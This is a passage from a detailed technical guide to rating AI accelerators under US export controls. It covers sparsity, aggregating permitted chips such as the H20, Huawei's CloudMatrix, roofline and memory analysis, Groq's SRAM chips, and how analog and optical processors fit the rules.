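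The gain is even smaller in training. The zeros have to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products, and that direction changes between the forward and backward passes, so a pattern of zeros that works for one pass generally doesn't work for the other. The weights also keep changing, so one that is near zero now may matter later. Haziza and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse activations made feed-forward layers up to 1.3 times as fast in training without loss of accuracy, in models whose activation function already produces many zeros. If those layers took 60% of the training time, a 1.3-fold speedup would make the whole run about 16% faster.

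An assessor can reasonably use the dense speed alone if the buyer wants to train models. For language model inference, a sparsity allowance of 15% to 30% is enough, and it is needed only if the buyer has a retrained model or a chip like Rubin.

### Why mixture-of-experts models don't benefit

Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused for each token. These weights belong to whole blocks, called experts, that the model's router did not choose, whereas sparse hardware exploits zeros inside a matrix.

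The software never sends the experts that the router didn't choose to the multipliers, so the chip has nothing to skip. The chosen experts are ordinary dense matrices, with no 2:4 pattern of zeros, so they run at the dense speed. Xiao treats the two kinds of sparsity separately even on Moffett's chip, where an ordinary processor core decides which expert to run and the sparse units handle only pruned weights.

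A developer could prune the weights inside each expert, but this would reduce accuracy and require retraining, as it would in any other model. Any accelerator can save computation by skipping idle experts, with or without a sparse mode, so that saving does not justify rating a chip at its sparse speed.

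## Adding up large purchases of permitted chips

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to each chip individually, so ten thousand chips that are each outside the entry remain outside it even when installed in one building. After rating a chip, an assessor's next step is to find out how many the buyer is getting and how many stronger chips that quantity would replace.

### Converting weak chips into strong ones

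The conversion starts with a ratio of speeds and then corrects for what each cluster wastes:

weak chips needed = strong chips × (strong speed ÷ weak speed) × (strong efficiency ÷ weak efficiency)

Speed here means a chip's peak rate for whichever resource limits the job. Efficiency is the share of that peak the cluster delivers over the whole job, counting time lost to stoppages.

Arithmetic throughput usually limits training. The H100 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 (15,800 versus 2,368), so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s before losses. TechNode (2024) gives a similar ratio, but *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which can't be right for matrix arithmetic.

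Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast chips can generate a model's answers. The H20 has 1.2 times the H100's bandwidth, so about 8,400 H20s would match 10,000 H100s at this task. An assessor who used the training ratio here would be wrong by a factor of eight.

The efficiency term depends partly on memory size. Training with the common Adam method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes. That fills at least 14 H100s, 12 H20s or 47 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Chips spend more time exchanging partial results when a model is spread across more of them, and this seriously handicaps the gaming cards but not the H20s.

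The H20 also has links as fast as the H100's but does arithmetic much more slowly, so chips in the same server should spend less time waiting for each other. Between servers, however, the H20 cluster needs 6.7 times as many network ports as the H100 cluster to give each chip the same connection.

A harder problem is giving all the chips enough work. Training updates the weights once per batch of examples, and very large batches have diminishing returns. Suppose a batch has 2,048 text sequences and each copy of the model is split across 64 chips, arranged in eight stages like an assembly line. The 10,000 H100s hold 156 copies, which get 13 sequences each and keep every stage busy about 65% of the time. The 67,000 H20s hold 1,047 copies, which get only about two sequences each, so the stages are busy 22% of the time. A competent developer would choose a better layout or a larger batch, but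 the example shows why 6.7 H20s per H100 is probably too low for one very large run.

Failures also grow with the number of chips. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would stop about every five hours and 67,000 H20s about every 45 minutes. If each stop lasted 15 minutes, the H100s would run 95% of the time and the H20s 75%. Matching the H100s would then take about 93,000 H20s, including enough to offset failures among the added chips. With five-minute stops, it would take about 74,000. These figures are rough, because the H20 runs cooler and may fail less often.

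### Power, space and price

The table compares the two clusters before any efficiency losses. It assumes eight chips per server, four servers per rack, and 4 kW per server for everything except the accelerators.

| | 10,000 H100s | 67,000 H20s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic, PFLOPS | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1.0 |
| Memory, petabytes | 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Accelerator power, MW | 7 | 27 | 3.8 |
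| Server power, MW | 12 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Racks | 313 | 2,094 | 6.7 |

An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so replacing H100s with H20s increases power use by less than it increases the number of chips. The processors and fans in each extra server also draw power, so the H20s use 5 times as much power when complete servers are counted, compared with 3.8 times for the chips alone.

*Nvidia set to make $12B from AI chip sales in China* (Wu, 2024) puts the price of an H20 at $12,000 to $13,000, so 67,000 of them would cost $800 million to $870 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 newer GB200 GPUs has an all-in cost of about $3.9 million, and says this is 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per GPU as for the H100. That implies about $33,000 per H100, or $330 million for the whole H100 cluster, including networking and storage. The H20 buyer therefore pays about two and a half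 times as much for the chips alone as the H100 buyer pays for the whole cluster, which a large company or a state could afford if it had no better option.

### H20s and gaming cards in bulk

Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that NVIDIA shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion. These figures match a mid-2024 SemiAnalysis forecast, so they may not be independent of it. They are plausible, since NVIDIA reported about $17 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong for the fiscal year ending in January 2025. A million H20s have the total arithmetic throughput of about 150,000 H100s and the total memory bandwidth of almost 1.2 million.

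H20 orders rose in early 2025 as buyers expected a ban. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports at least $16 billion in orders over three months, which would be about 1.3 million chips. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* says those three companies alone asked for about a million, roughly a year's supply, but received fewer. NVIDIA's accounts show $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending in April 2025, or around 370,000 chips at 2024 prices.

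At least one buyer trained a large model on H20s. Tencent says in its documentation for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, that it used the chips. Gupta and colleagues found that the published training script ran eight GPUs per server with direct transfers between servers. Tencent reports 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, which implies about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H20s could do that in about six weeks.

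Gaming cards are a poorer substitute. By TPP, 3.4 RTX 4090Ds equal an H100. But NVIDIA's gaming cards run 16-bit matrix arithmetic at half speed when they sum the products at 32 bits, as training normally requires. The practical ratio is therefore about 6.7, the same as for the H20. The cards also have a quarter of the H20's memory and no fast links. NVIDIA's drivers stop them from exchanging data directly, but Gupta and colleagues note that a start-up, Tiny Corp., published modified drivers for the RTX 4090 that allow it.

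Chinese workshops have refitted RTX 4090s for servers by moving the GPU to a thinner board with a different fan and sometimes 48 GB of memory. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that one factory manager had dismantled more than 4,000 gaming cards in a month. If all were RTX 4090s, their combined arithmetic throughput for training would equal that of about 670 H100s. No reliable national total seems to exist.

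### Huawei's large systems

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows how many chips a designer can combine when the network is good, though its Ascend 910C processors, with a TPP of about 12,500, are not permitted chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that TSMC made most of the silicon and that Huawei obtained it through another company despite US sanctions.

The system joins 384 of these chips. Each is about a third as fast at arithmetic as a GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, but the system has more than five times as many chips.

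| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic, PFLOPS | 300 | 180 |
| Memory capacity, relative | 3.6 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, relative | 2.1 | 1 |
| Power, kW | 559 | 145 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |

Based on power figures from Tom's Hardware, Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5. Huawei's system also does only about a tenth as much arithmetic per rack.

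Much of the extra equipment is networking. Four of the 16 racks hold only switches, and Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that, with this network, data exchange between chips in different servers is less than 3% slower than between chips in one server. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a separate network that can connect several of these systems to each other and to servers using the older 910B chip.

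Tom's Hardware also reports Huawei's claim that the system generates more tokens per unit of arithmetic than NVIDIA chips running SGLang, a common program for serving language models. The claim concerns inference, and the measure doesn't account for electricity use.

In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei planned to put 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, covering about 1,000 square metres, and to reach 8 million TFLOPS at 8-bit precision. That would match about 4,100 H100s. Each chip would have a TPP of only about 8,000, well below the 910C's, so the growth comes from the number of chips and the links between them. These figures are Huawei's own plans, not measurements of the system in use.

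### Where numbers can replace speed

Large numbers of weak chips are best suited to serving many users, because each group of chips can hold its own copy of the model and answer different people. A failure interrupts only the few conversations the affected group is handling. Generating training data works the same way. A fleet of 67,000 H20s would do both jobs very well, since it has eight times the total memory bandwidth of the 10,000 H100s.

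Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, often works even on gaming cards. Suppose eight RTX 4090Ds each hold a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model. To update every weight at 16 bits, each card must exchange about 28 GB at each step, which takes nearly a second over the cards' slow links but only 0.06 seconds between H20s. Many developers instead train a small set of added weights. Exchanging updates for 40 million added weights takes the 4090Ds about 4 milliseconds, so their slow links cause little delay.

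Combining many permitted chips is hardest when the goal is to train a frontier model from scratch. Huawei's CloudMatrix paper explains that splitting individual layers or experts across chips requires frequent small exchanges of data, so many operators keep each group of chips that shares a layer or expert inside one server. A buyer whose chips have slow links can't fix this by adding more of the same chips. The H20 and the 910C avoid much of the problem because their links are fast.

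Limited power can also rule out replacing H100s with H20s. In a building with a fixed electricity supply, the H20 cluster would have about a fifth of the H100 cluster's training capacity. Patel and colleagues argue that China as a whole is short of chips but has plenty of power, having added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the entire US grid. A national programme could therefore tolerate the extra consumption, though each site would still need a large enough grid connection.

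Memory may be the tighter limit, because weak chips need a lot of it. Each 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million chips. They also suspect that some Chinese buyers import permitted packages with a cheap logic die just to remove the HBM. If so, the compute rating of those packages hardly matters to those buyers.

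### Seeing the purchases as a whole

An assessor needs to know how many chips of each model there are, who controls them and how they are connected. Each available record gives only part of this information.

Sales records are the most direct evidence, but published accounts give revenue instead of the number of chips sold. NVIDIA did not break down its $2.4 billion of quarterly Hopper sales to China by model, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $12,500 each, that would buy 192,000 H20s, with the combined arithmetic throughput of 29,000 H100s. At $27,000, a price that press reports have given for the H200, it would buy 89,000 H200s, with three times the throughput of those H20s. The number of chips sold also differs from the number in use. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion at that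 price, far more than the quarter's sales, and none was yet running in mainland China. Company forecasts don't help either, because NVIDIA's outlook excludes Chinese data-centre revenue, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

**Licence applications** use a better unit, total TPP. The August 2026 text of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, on CustomsMobile, requires applicants for AI chips to state the total TPP of each item, summed over all the chips. For products in 3A090.a, they must also attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The November 2026 rule amended this part of the regulations, so an assessor should check that both requirements still apply. The main weakness of licence applications is that they don't cover chips that need no licence. NVIDIA could sell a million H20s in 2024 without creating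 this record because the H20 was outside 3A090.

**Country totals** would show the combined effect of many sellers. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted most countries 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's licence exception for low processing performance, which depended on a buyer's total for the year. The remaining limit for China is the 50% cap on H200-class exports, which rises with US sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, compared with 390,000 from Huawei's 2026 production.

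A country total based on licences also misses domestically made and smuggled chips. Lewis cites estimates that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If most were as fast as an H100, they added nearly as much arithmetic capacity as all the H20s NVIDIA is thought to have shipped that year.

**Facility totals** come closest to measuring a usable cluster, but the November rule counts only controlled chips toward its threshold of 12 million TPP. A foreign data centre with 67,000 H20s would have 159 million TPP, 13 times the threshold, and none of it would count. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting 11 million TPP at each of ten unlinked sites, though splitting the chips this way would suit serving users better than a single training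 run.

It is also unclear whose use counts towards the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes computing provided to "a" company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If a data centre gives ten unrelated Chinese firms 2 million TPP each, it is below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the second. An operator in that position should ask BIS which reading applies. The National Law Review says exporters should keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers. An assessor can ask for these records.

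Electricity use provides a rough check on a declared total. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their GPU imports and their power use. Neither is enough alone, since 27 MW of accelerator power could run either 67,000 H20s or 38,000 H100s, and the H100s would have almost four times the total arithmetic throughput. An assessor who also had the import records could tell which chips the data centre is likely to hold.

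## Checking memory and interconnect

An H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed and about 120% of its memory bandwidth, so it can be much slower or slightly faster than an H100, depending on the job. The roofline model, a standard method for predicting which resource will limit a program's speed, shows where the H20 goes from faster to slower.

### The roofline model

A chip can work no faster than its arithmetic units allow, and no faster than its memory can supply them with data:

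attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a job does for each byte it reads from memory. A job's attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic speed, then levels off. The value at which it levels off is called the ridge point and equals peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. Faster arithmetic doesn't help jobs below the ridge point, because memory bandwidth limits their speed.

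*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on tuning language-model servers, gives 8-bit ridge points of about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20.

Generating text for one user takes 2 operations per byte with 8-bit weights, or 1 with 16-bit weights, which matches the range in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Answering 32 users together raises the 8-bit figure to 64, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Prompt processing and training both handle thousands of tokens at once, so they normally fall far above either chip's ridge point.

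### The H20 against the H100

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB and fits on one H20 or one H100. Generating each token for one user requires reading all the weights once, so the H20 can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48. The table also gives upper limits for larger jobs. It counts only the weights, not the stored conversations.

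| Job | Operations per byte | H20, tokens/s | H100, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, 1 user | 2 | 57 | 48 |
| Generation, 32 users | 64 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| Generation, 128 users | 256 | 2,110 | 6,130 |
| Reading a 4,000-token prompt | 8,000 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20 is 19% faster than the H100 up to its ridge point of 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and processes prompts 6.7 times as fast.

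Published figures support the general picture, with some important exceptions. *Ban the H20*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the H20 has 20% more peak tokens per second than the H100. This figure is so close to the calculated 19% that it may come from the specifications rather than a test.

Real chips fall short of the speed their memory bandwidth should allow. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user generation on an H100 with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and got 19% to 31% of that speed. Better software helps, and *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reached 64% to 67% on a B200. If the H100's lost time came from fixed delays that the H20 shares, the H20's lead over the H100 on such small models would shrink from 19% to about 5%.

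Server tests by LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang serving software, show a larger exception. LMSYS ran DeepSeek's large mixture-of-experts models on eight-chip servers. It reported the H20 results in *Together with SGLang* (2025) and the H100 results in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

| Per server | H20 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, tokens/s | 16,500 | 52,300 | 3.2 |
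| Output, tokens/s | 5,700 | 22,300 | 3.9 |
| Prompt length, tokens | 4,096 | 2,000 | |

The H100's speed advantage on input is half the theoretical factor of 6.7. With 37 billion active parameters, these speeds correspond to about 52% of the H20's peak arithmetic and 24% of the H100's, so the weaker chip used a larger share of its capacity. Its memory probably also helped narrow the gap. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised inference chips, simulated an H100 with 40% less memory bandwidth and found that prompts took 17% longer, mainly because some steps between the matrix multiplications depend on memory speed.

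If memory had limited both chips, the H20 should have matched or beaten the H100 on output. The difference in prompt length exaggerates the H100's lead, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of almost four. Two likely causes are large batches and DeepSeek's attention design, in which 128 attention units share one compressed record of each earlier token. By calculation, this design takes about 240 operations per byte at 16 bits, well above the H20's 16-bit ridge point of 37 and below the H100's 295. An assessor therefore needs to know the buyer's model and typical batch size before treating the H20 as equal to an H100 for inference.

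When serving one user at a time, the H20 still compares well with much newer chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) measured 271 tokens per second on one server of H20s with 141 GB of memory each, against a reported 384 on the B300. The B300 has about 15 times the H20's 8-bit arithmetic speed but generated tokens only 1.42 times as fast, which is much closer to the ratio of their memory bandwidths. The B300 figure comes from a separate test, so the comparison is approximate.

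### Why long answers favour fast memory

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This shifts most of the processing time from reading the prompt, where the H20 is weak, to generating tokens.

For one user running the 70-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token prompt, the H20 takes 1.9 seconds to process the prompt and the H100 takes 0.3 seconds. The H20 then generates each token 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it catches up after about 470 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the H20 finishes in 177 seconds and the H100 in 209.

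Long answers also fill memory, because the chip stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token so far. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 1.6 GB at 8 bits. Beside the weights, an H100 has room for six such conversations and an H20 for 15, so the H20 can produce about 2.5 times as many tokens in total. This advantage largely disappears when eight chips share one copy of the weights, because both kinds of server then have plenty of memory and the H20's slower arithmetic limits the larger batches.

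Generation has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many problems and trains it on the successful attempts, and generating the attempts can take much of the computing time. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues on these grounds that inference is now central to building better models. The argument is good for this later stage of training, but a developer first needs a trained base model, and the H20 remains a poor substitute when training one.

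### The control on high-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, US rules did not control HBM sold separately from processors, so a Chinese designer could make its own processor and buy the memory abroad. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the December rule as extending the chip controls to memory.

The new paragraph, 3A090.c, controls HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth divided by the area of the memory package or stack. An HBM3 stack, the type on the H100, delivers up to 819 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², a density of almost 7. The first HBM2 stacks, from 2016, have a density of about 2.8. The GDDR7 chips on a gaming card reach only about 0.7, so the threshold separates HBM from GDDR7.

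As with performance density, a designer can lower the figure by increasing the area. An HBM3 stack would need a package of more than 410 mm², half the size of the H100's die, to bring the figure down to the threshold. Few packages that big would fit around a processor, so this doesn't look practical.

3A090.c leaves a more useful gap because it excludes HBM already packaged with a processor if the combined chip's main function is processing. NVIDIA could still ship H20s with 96 GB of HBM each for four months after the rule, until the letter of April 2025. Morrison Foerster note that the new data-centre requirement of November 2026 doesn't cover HBM sold separately.

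Huawei and other Chinese companies also stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the restrictions took effect, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

### Training over slower links

Connections between chips add another limit to the roofline. A job can't finish before its slowest link has carried all the data the chips exchange over it.

If eight chips split every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model and read a 4,000-token prompt, each chip has to send about 18 GB to the others.

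| Shortest time, ms | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 8 bits | 35 | 35 | 237 |
| Exchange between chips | 41 | 92 | 41 |

The H800's slower links raise the minimum time from 41 to 92 milliseconds. The H20 has fast links, but its arithmetic takes so long that link speed hardly matters.

DeepSeek avoided this layout when it trained V3 on H800s. It divided the model into 16 consecutive stages instead of splitting individual layers, and spread the experts in each stage over eight servers. Most of the heavy traffic was then tokens travelling to their experts and back, and the network between servers was the slowest part of the route. According to DeepSeek's technical report, this network carried 50 GB/s per chip, compared with 160 GB/s for the links inside a server. NVIDIA had slowed only the links inside the server to make the H800, so the export limit had little effect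 on DeepSeek's main bottleneck.

The network was still a serious problem. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers made three main changes:

- **Limited routing.** Each token went to experts on at most four servers. It crossed the network once per server, and the faster internal links carried it to the right chips.
- **Overlapping work.** A schedule called DualPipe fed batches into both ends of the sequence of stages, so that a chip could calculate for one batch while exchanging data for another.
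- **Reserved processor blocks.** Custom software assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to moving data.

The reserved blocks took up 15% of the chip, DualPipe needed two copies of the model's parameters, and the routing limit constrained the model's design. The greatest demand may have been for skilled labour, because the engineers had to write communication code at a very low level.

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. That implies about 340 TFLOPS per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak for its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, without using FP8. But mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, and DeepSeek never repeated the run on H100s, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall came from the H800's links. The run proves that a capable developer can train a leading model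 on H800s. An assessor shouldn't count on weak interconnect to prevent training when it is a chip's only weakness.

### Testing the January 2026 definition

The January 2026 policy set limits on both TPP and DRAM bandwidth for chips eligible for case-by-case review. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled NVIDIA chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These figures match the B300's TPP divided by that of the H20 and the H200, respectively. The gap in memory bandwidth shrinks only from 2-fold to 1.7-fold, so a buyer who mainly serves single users gains far less from the change than the TPP figures suggest.

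The definition works well for DRAM inside the package. A designer can't avoid it by putting an extra chip between the processor and the memory, because the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't treat connections within a package as interconnect.

A limit on memory bandwidth is easier to evade with DRAM outside the package. Suppose a chip has 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and reaches more DRAM at 2,000 GB/s over its external links. The vendor may count the 2,000 GB/s as interconnect bandwidth, which the rules don't limit. The chip then passes at 6,000 GB/s, although it can read from memory at 8,000 GB/s, as fast as a B200. The vendor has to declare both numbers, so a reviewer can add them together and refuse the licence.

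SRAM on the processor die doesn't count at all, however fast it is.

### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

Groq, a US start-up, built its first accelerator without any DRAM. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) lists 230 MB of SRAM per card, with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s. That is 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Unlike processors that compute inside their memory, the accelerator has conventional arithmetic units, so its TPP is easy to calculate. Its 8-bit speed of about 750 TOPS gives a TPP of 6,000.

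The chip falls under 3A090.a when sold for data centres because its TPP is above 4,800. It is well within both numerical limits of the January 2026 policy, with 29% of the permitted TPP and no DRAM bandwidth. If SRAM bandwidth counted, the chip's bandwidth would be twelve times the 6,500 GB/s limit.

A designer could go further and take a chip like this out of 3A090 altogether, though no known product does this. Groq's die measures about 725 mm², all of it applicable area, and the SRAM that fills much of it lowers the performance density. If the designer cut arithmetic to 280 TOPS, the TPP would be 2,240 and the density 3.1, just outside the entry. The ridge point would still be 3.5 operations per byte. Generating text for one user takes only 2 operations per byte, so the cut would not slow it.

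Such fast memory has very little capacity. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on one H20, but its weights alone would fill 305 Groq chips, more than four racks of 72. Those chips have a combined TPP of 1.8 million, as much as 116 H100s. Each user with a 10,000-token conversation would need about seven more chips for the KV cache. In 2023, Groq reported about 300 tokens per second per user on a 70-billion-parameter model, five times the H20's limit. The speedup is far smaller than the ratio of total bandwidths because the chips hold different layers and work largely in turn.

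SRAM chips therefore suit buyers who want fast answers from a widely used model, but not buyers who are short of money, space or power. An assessor can't see this difference in a single chip's rating, but would see it in the size of the order.

### Reports of Groq chips for China

NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in late 2025 and announced the Groq 3 in March 2026 as a companion to its Rubin GPUs. The GPU processes the prompt, and the Groq chip helps generate the answer. The same week, *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, said NVIDIA was preparing a version for China. According to one source, that version was not downgraded. Jensen Huang called the story "totally false" two days later.

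In August, The Information reported that NVIDIA would begin small shipments of Groq-based LPUs to China by the end of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, two NVIDIA employees told The Information that the silicon was unchanged because it already fell within US export rules. They also said NVIDIA had rewritten the software so the chip could work alongside processors available in China.

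NVIDIA called the report incorrect and said it had no sales of these chips in China and no "China-specific" version planned. That statement doesn't rule out selling the standard chip there later, which is what the employees described. However, the employees were anonymous, there have been two denials, and neither report shows that a Chinese customer has received one of the chips.

The claim that the chip falls within the rules also needs checking. If the Groq 3 has at least the TPP of Groq's first chip, selling it to China requires a licence. It might meet the numerical limits for case-by-case review, but the policy's summary covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the policy took effect, and NVIDIA announced the Groq 3 two months later. An assessor should first calculate the chip's TPP and density, then rate it together with the processor the buyer plans to use alongside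 it. An H20 paired with an SRAM chip would be weak at processing prompts but very fast at generating answers.

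## Rating in-memory, analog and optical processors

An assessor can rate an ordinary accelerator by counting its multipliers and multiplying by the clock speed. Other processors do their arithmetic among memory cells, with electric currents, or with light. Digital in-memory processors fit the US rule fairly well. For an analog or optical chip, the assessor has to decide whether the rule applies and, if it does, which of several very different numbers to use.

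### How each type multiplies

**Digital in-memory processors** place simple logic gates among the memory cells, so the weights don't travel to a separate multiplier. To multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 5 (101 in binary), the chip feeds in the 5 one bit at a time. The gates output the weight when the bit is 1 and zero when it is 0. An adder then combines these outputs by place value (3 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 15), and the result is exact. In a looser version of the idea, each small core has ordinary arithmetic units beside its own memory.

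**Analog arrays** store each weight as a conductance, which is how easily a memory cell lets current through. The inputs are voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on the same column add up. With 0.2 volts on a cell of 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts on a cell of 30, the column carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamps. A grid of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiply-accumulates in one read. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the column currents back into digital numbers.

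**Optical circuits** send light through modulators, which pass an adjustable fraction of it. If the input sets a beam to 0.8 of full brightness and a second modulator passes half, the beam comes out at 0.4. A detector adds up the light from many beams. Optical parts are far larger than transistors, so the matrices are small. The results also normally have to return to electronics between layers.

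### What "digital processing units" covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered analog chips explicitly in October 2022. One paragraph of the original 3A090 dealt with "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units, and the notes named memristors (resistors that retain their setting) and photonics. BIS deleted that paragraph a year later. The entry now covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds, and its list of examples includes "in-memory processors". A BIS correction of February 2025 kept both phrases.

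A digital in-memory processor is plainly inside this wording. For analog arrays there are two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, an analog array's arithmetic doesn't count because the array is not a digital processing unit. The history supports this reading, since BIS wrote a paragraph on analog processors and then removed it. The TPP formula also requires a bit length for the inputs, which a voltage doesn't have.

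The broad reading covers any chip with at least one digital processing unit, and TPP then sums over "all processing units", including analog ones. Most practical analog chips would qualify, because they need digital logic to add partial results and run the steps between layers. For instance, WikiChip Fuse lists RISC-V processor cores among the features of analog chips from the US start-up Mythic. BIS also presented the 2023 text as a simplification that widened the control, and gave no reason for dropping analog chips.

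The broad reading seems somewhat better for a mixed chip, and the narrow one for a chip with no digital arithmetic. An exporter can't safely rely on either reading without asking BIS.

Performance density is undefined for Mythic's chips. WikiChip Fuse lists them as 40-nanometre designs, a generation with planar (flat) transistors. The density measure excludes die area made with planar transistors, so the chips' applicable area is zero. The sensible reading is that only the 4,800 TPP test applies. But if the designer added a 50 mm² controller die with non-planar transistors to a package with a TPP of 2,000, the density would be 40 and the package would fall under 3A090.a.

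Other entries fill part of the gap. Entry 3A991.p, which is lightly controlled, does not require the processing units to be digital. Entry 4A004 covers "optical computers" at any speed, but only if their logic elements are "directly coupled optical devices". An accelerator that multiplies with light and does everything else electronically does not fit that definition well.

### One array, several ratings

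Even if BIS confirmed that analog arithmetic counts, an assessor would still have to choose a bit length and decide what one operation is.

Suppose a chip holds 160 arrays, each with 256 rows and 256 columns. Each cell stores a 4-bit weight, and each array performs 100 million reads per second. The inputs are 8-bit numbers that arrive one bit at a time, as on/off voltages, so a full multiplication takes eight reads.

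| Convention | Rating, one array | Rating, whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, finished multiplications at 8 bits | 13 | 2,100 |
| TPP, each read at the weight's 4 bits | 52 | 8,400 |
| Finished multiplications at 5 effective bits | 8 | 1,300 |
| 2022 rule, one output per eight reads | 26 | 4,200 |
| 2022 rule, one output per read | 210 | 33,500 |

The first two rows both use the current formula. The first counts multiplications as a buyer with 8-bit inputs would, and it is the fairer comparison with a GPU. If the software can stop after one bit, the chip supports 1-bit inputs at the speed in the second row. That row then counts, even though it looks like double counting, because the rule takes the highest TPP of any format. An assessor therefore needs to know the narrowest input the chip accepts.

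The third row reflects noise, which arises because cells drift, wires lose voltage, and the output converter rounds the result. A signal-to-noise ratio of 32 decibels corresponds to about 5 bits, whatever the nominal width of the inputs. This figure helps predict whether a model will run well, but it is a poor legal measure because it varies with temperature, age and the individual chip.

In the 2022 rule, BIS multiplied every analog operation by 8 instead of determining its precision. It also counted 2N − 1 operations for an output with N inputs, and counted each weight as an input. A column with 256 inputs and 256 weights therefore counts as 1,023 operations, about twice the usual 512.

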